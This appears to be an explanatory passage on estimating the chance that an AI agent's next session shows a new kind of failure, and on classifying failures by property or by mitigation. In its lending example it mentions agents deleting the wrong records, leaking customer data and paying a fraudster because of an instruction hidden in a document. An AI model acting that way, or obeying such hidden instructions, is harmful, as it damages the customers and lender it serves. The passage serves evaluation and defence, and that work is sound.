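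A classic method for estimating how many animals belong to unseen species can also be used to estimate the chance that an agent's next session will reveal a new kind of failure. If 60 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 sessions, that chance is about 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that remains valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. In simulations based on real sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%.

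Grouping failures by property would make this calculation almost useless. Once the agent had failed on each of the eight properties, no new kind of failure could appear, so the estimated risk of one would be zero. But the next correctness failure might need a completely different repair from earlier ones, as the failures caused by agents' instruction files did.

One mitigation can protect several properties. A lender that requires a person to approve every deletion, email and payment could stop an agent from deleting the wrong records (correctness), sending a customer's data to a stranger (privacy) or paying a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in a document (security). Classifying failures by mitigation would group these three incidents together, although they harm different people and may create different legal duties.

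The mitigation rule works best when developers know enough about a failure to propose a repair. Outsiders who read about an incident in the news often know too little to do this, but they can usually see which requirement the system violated. The rule is also harder to apply when developers disagree about a requirement, such as which definition of fairness a loan model should satisfy.

Neither grouping reflects how much harm a failure does. Li and colleagues warn that their limit covers only the probability of a new kind of failure, not the harm it would do.
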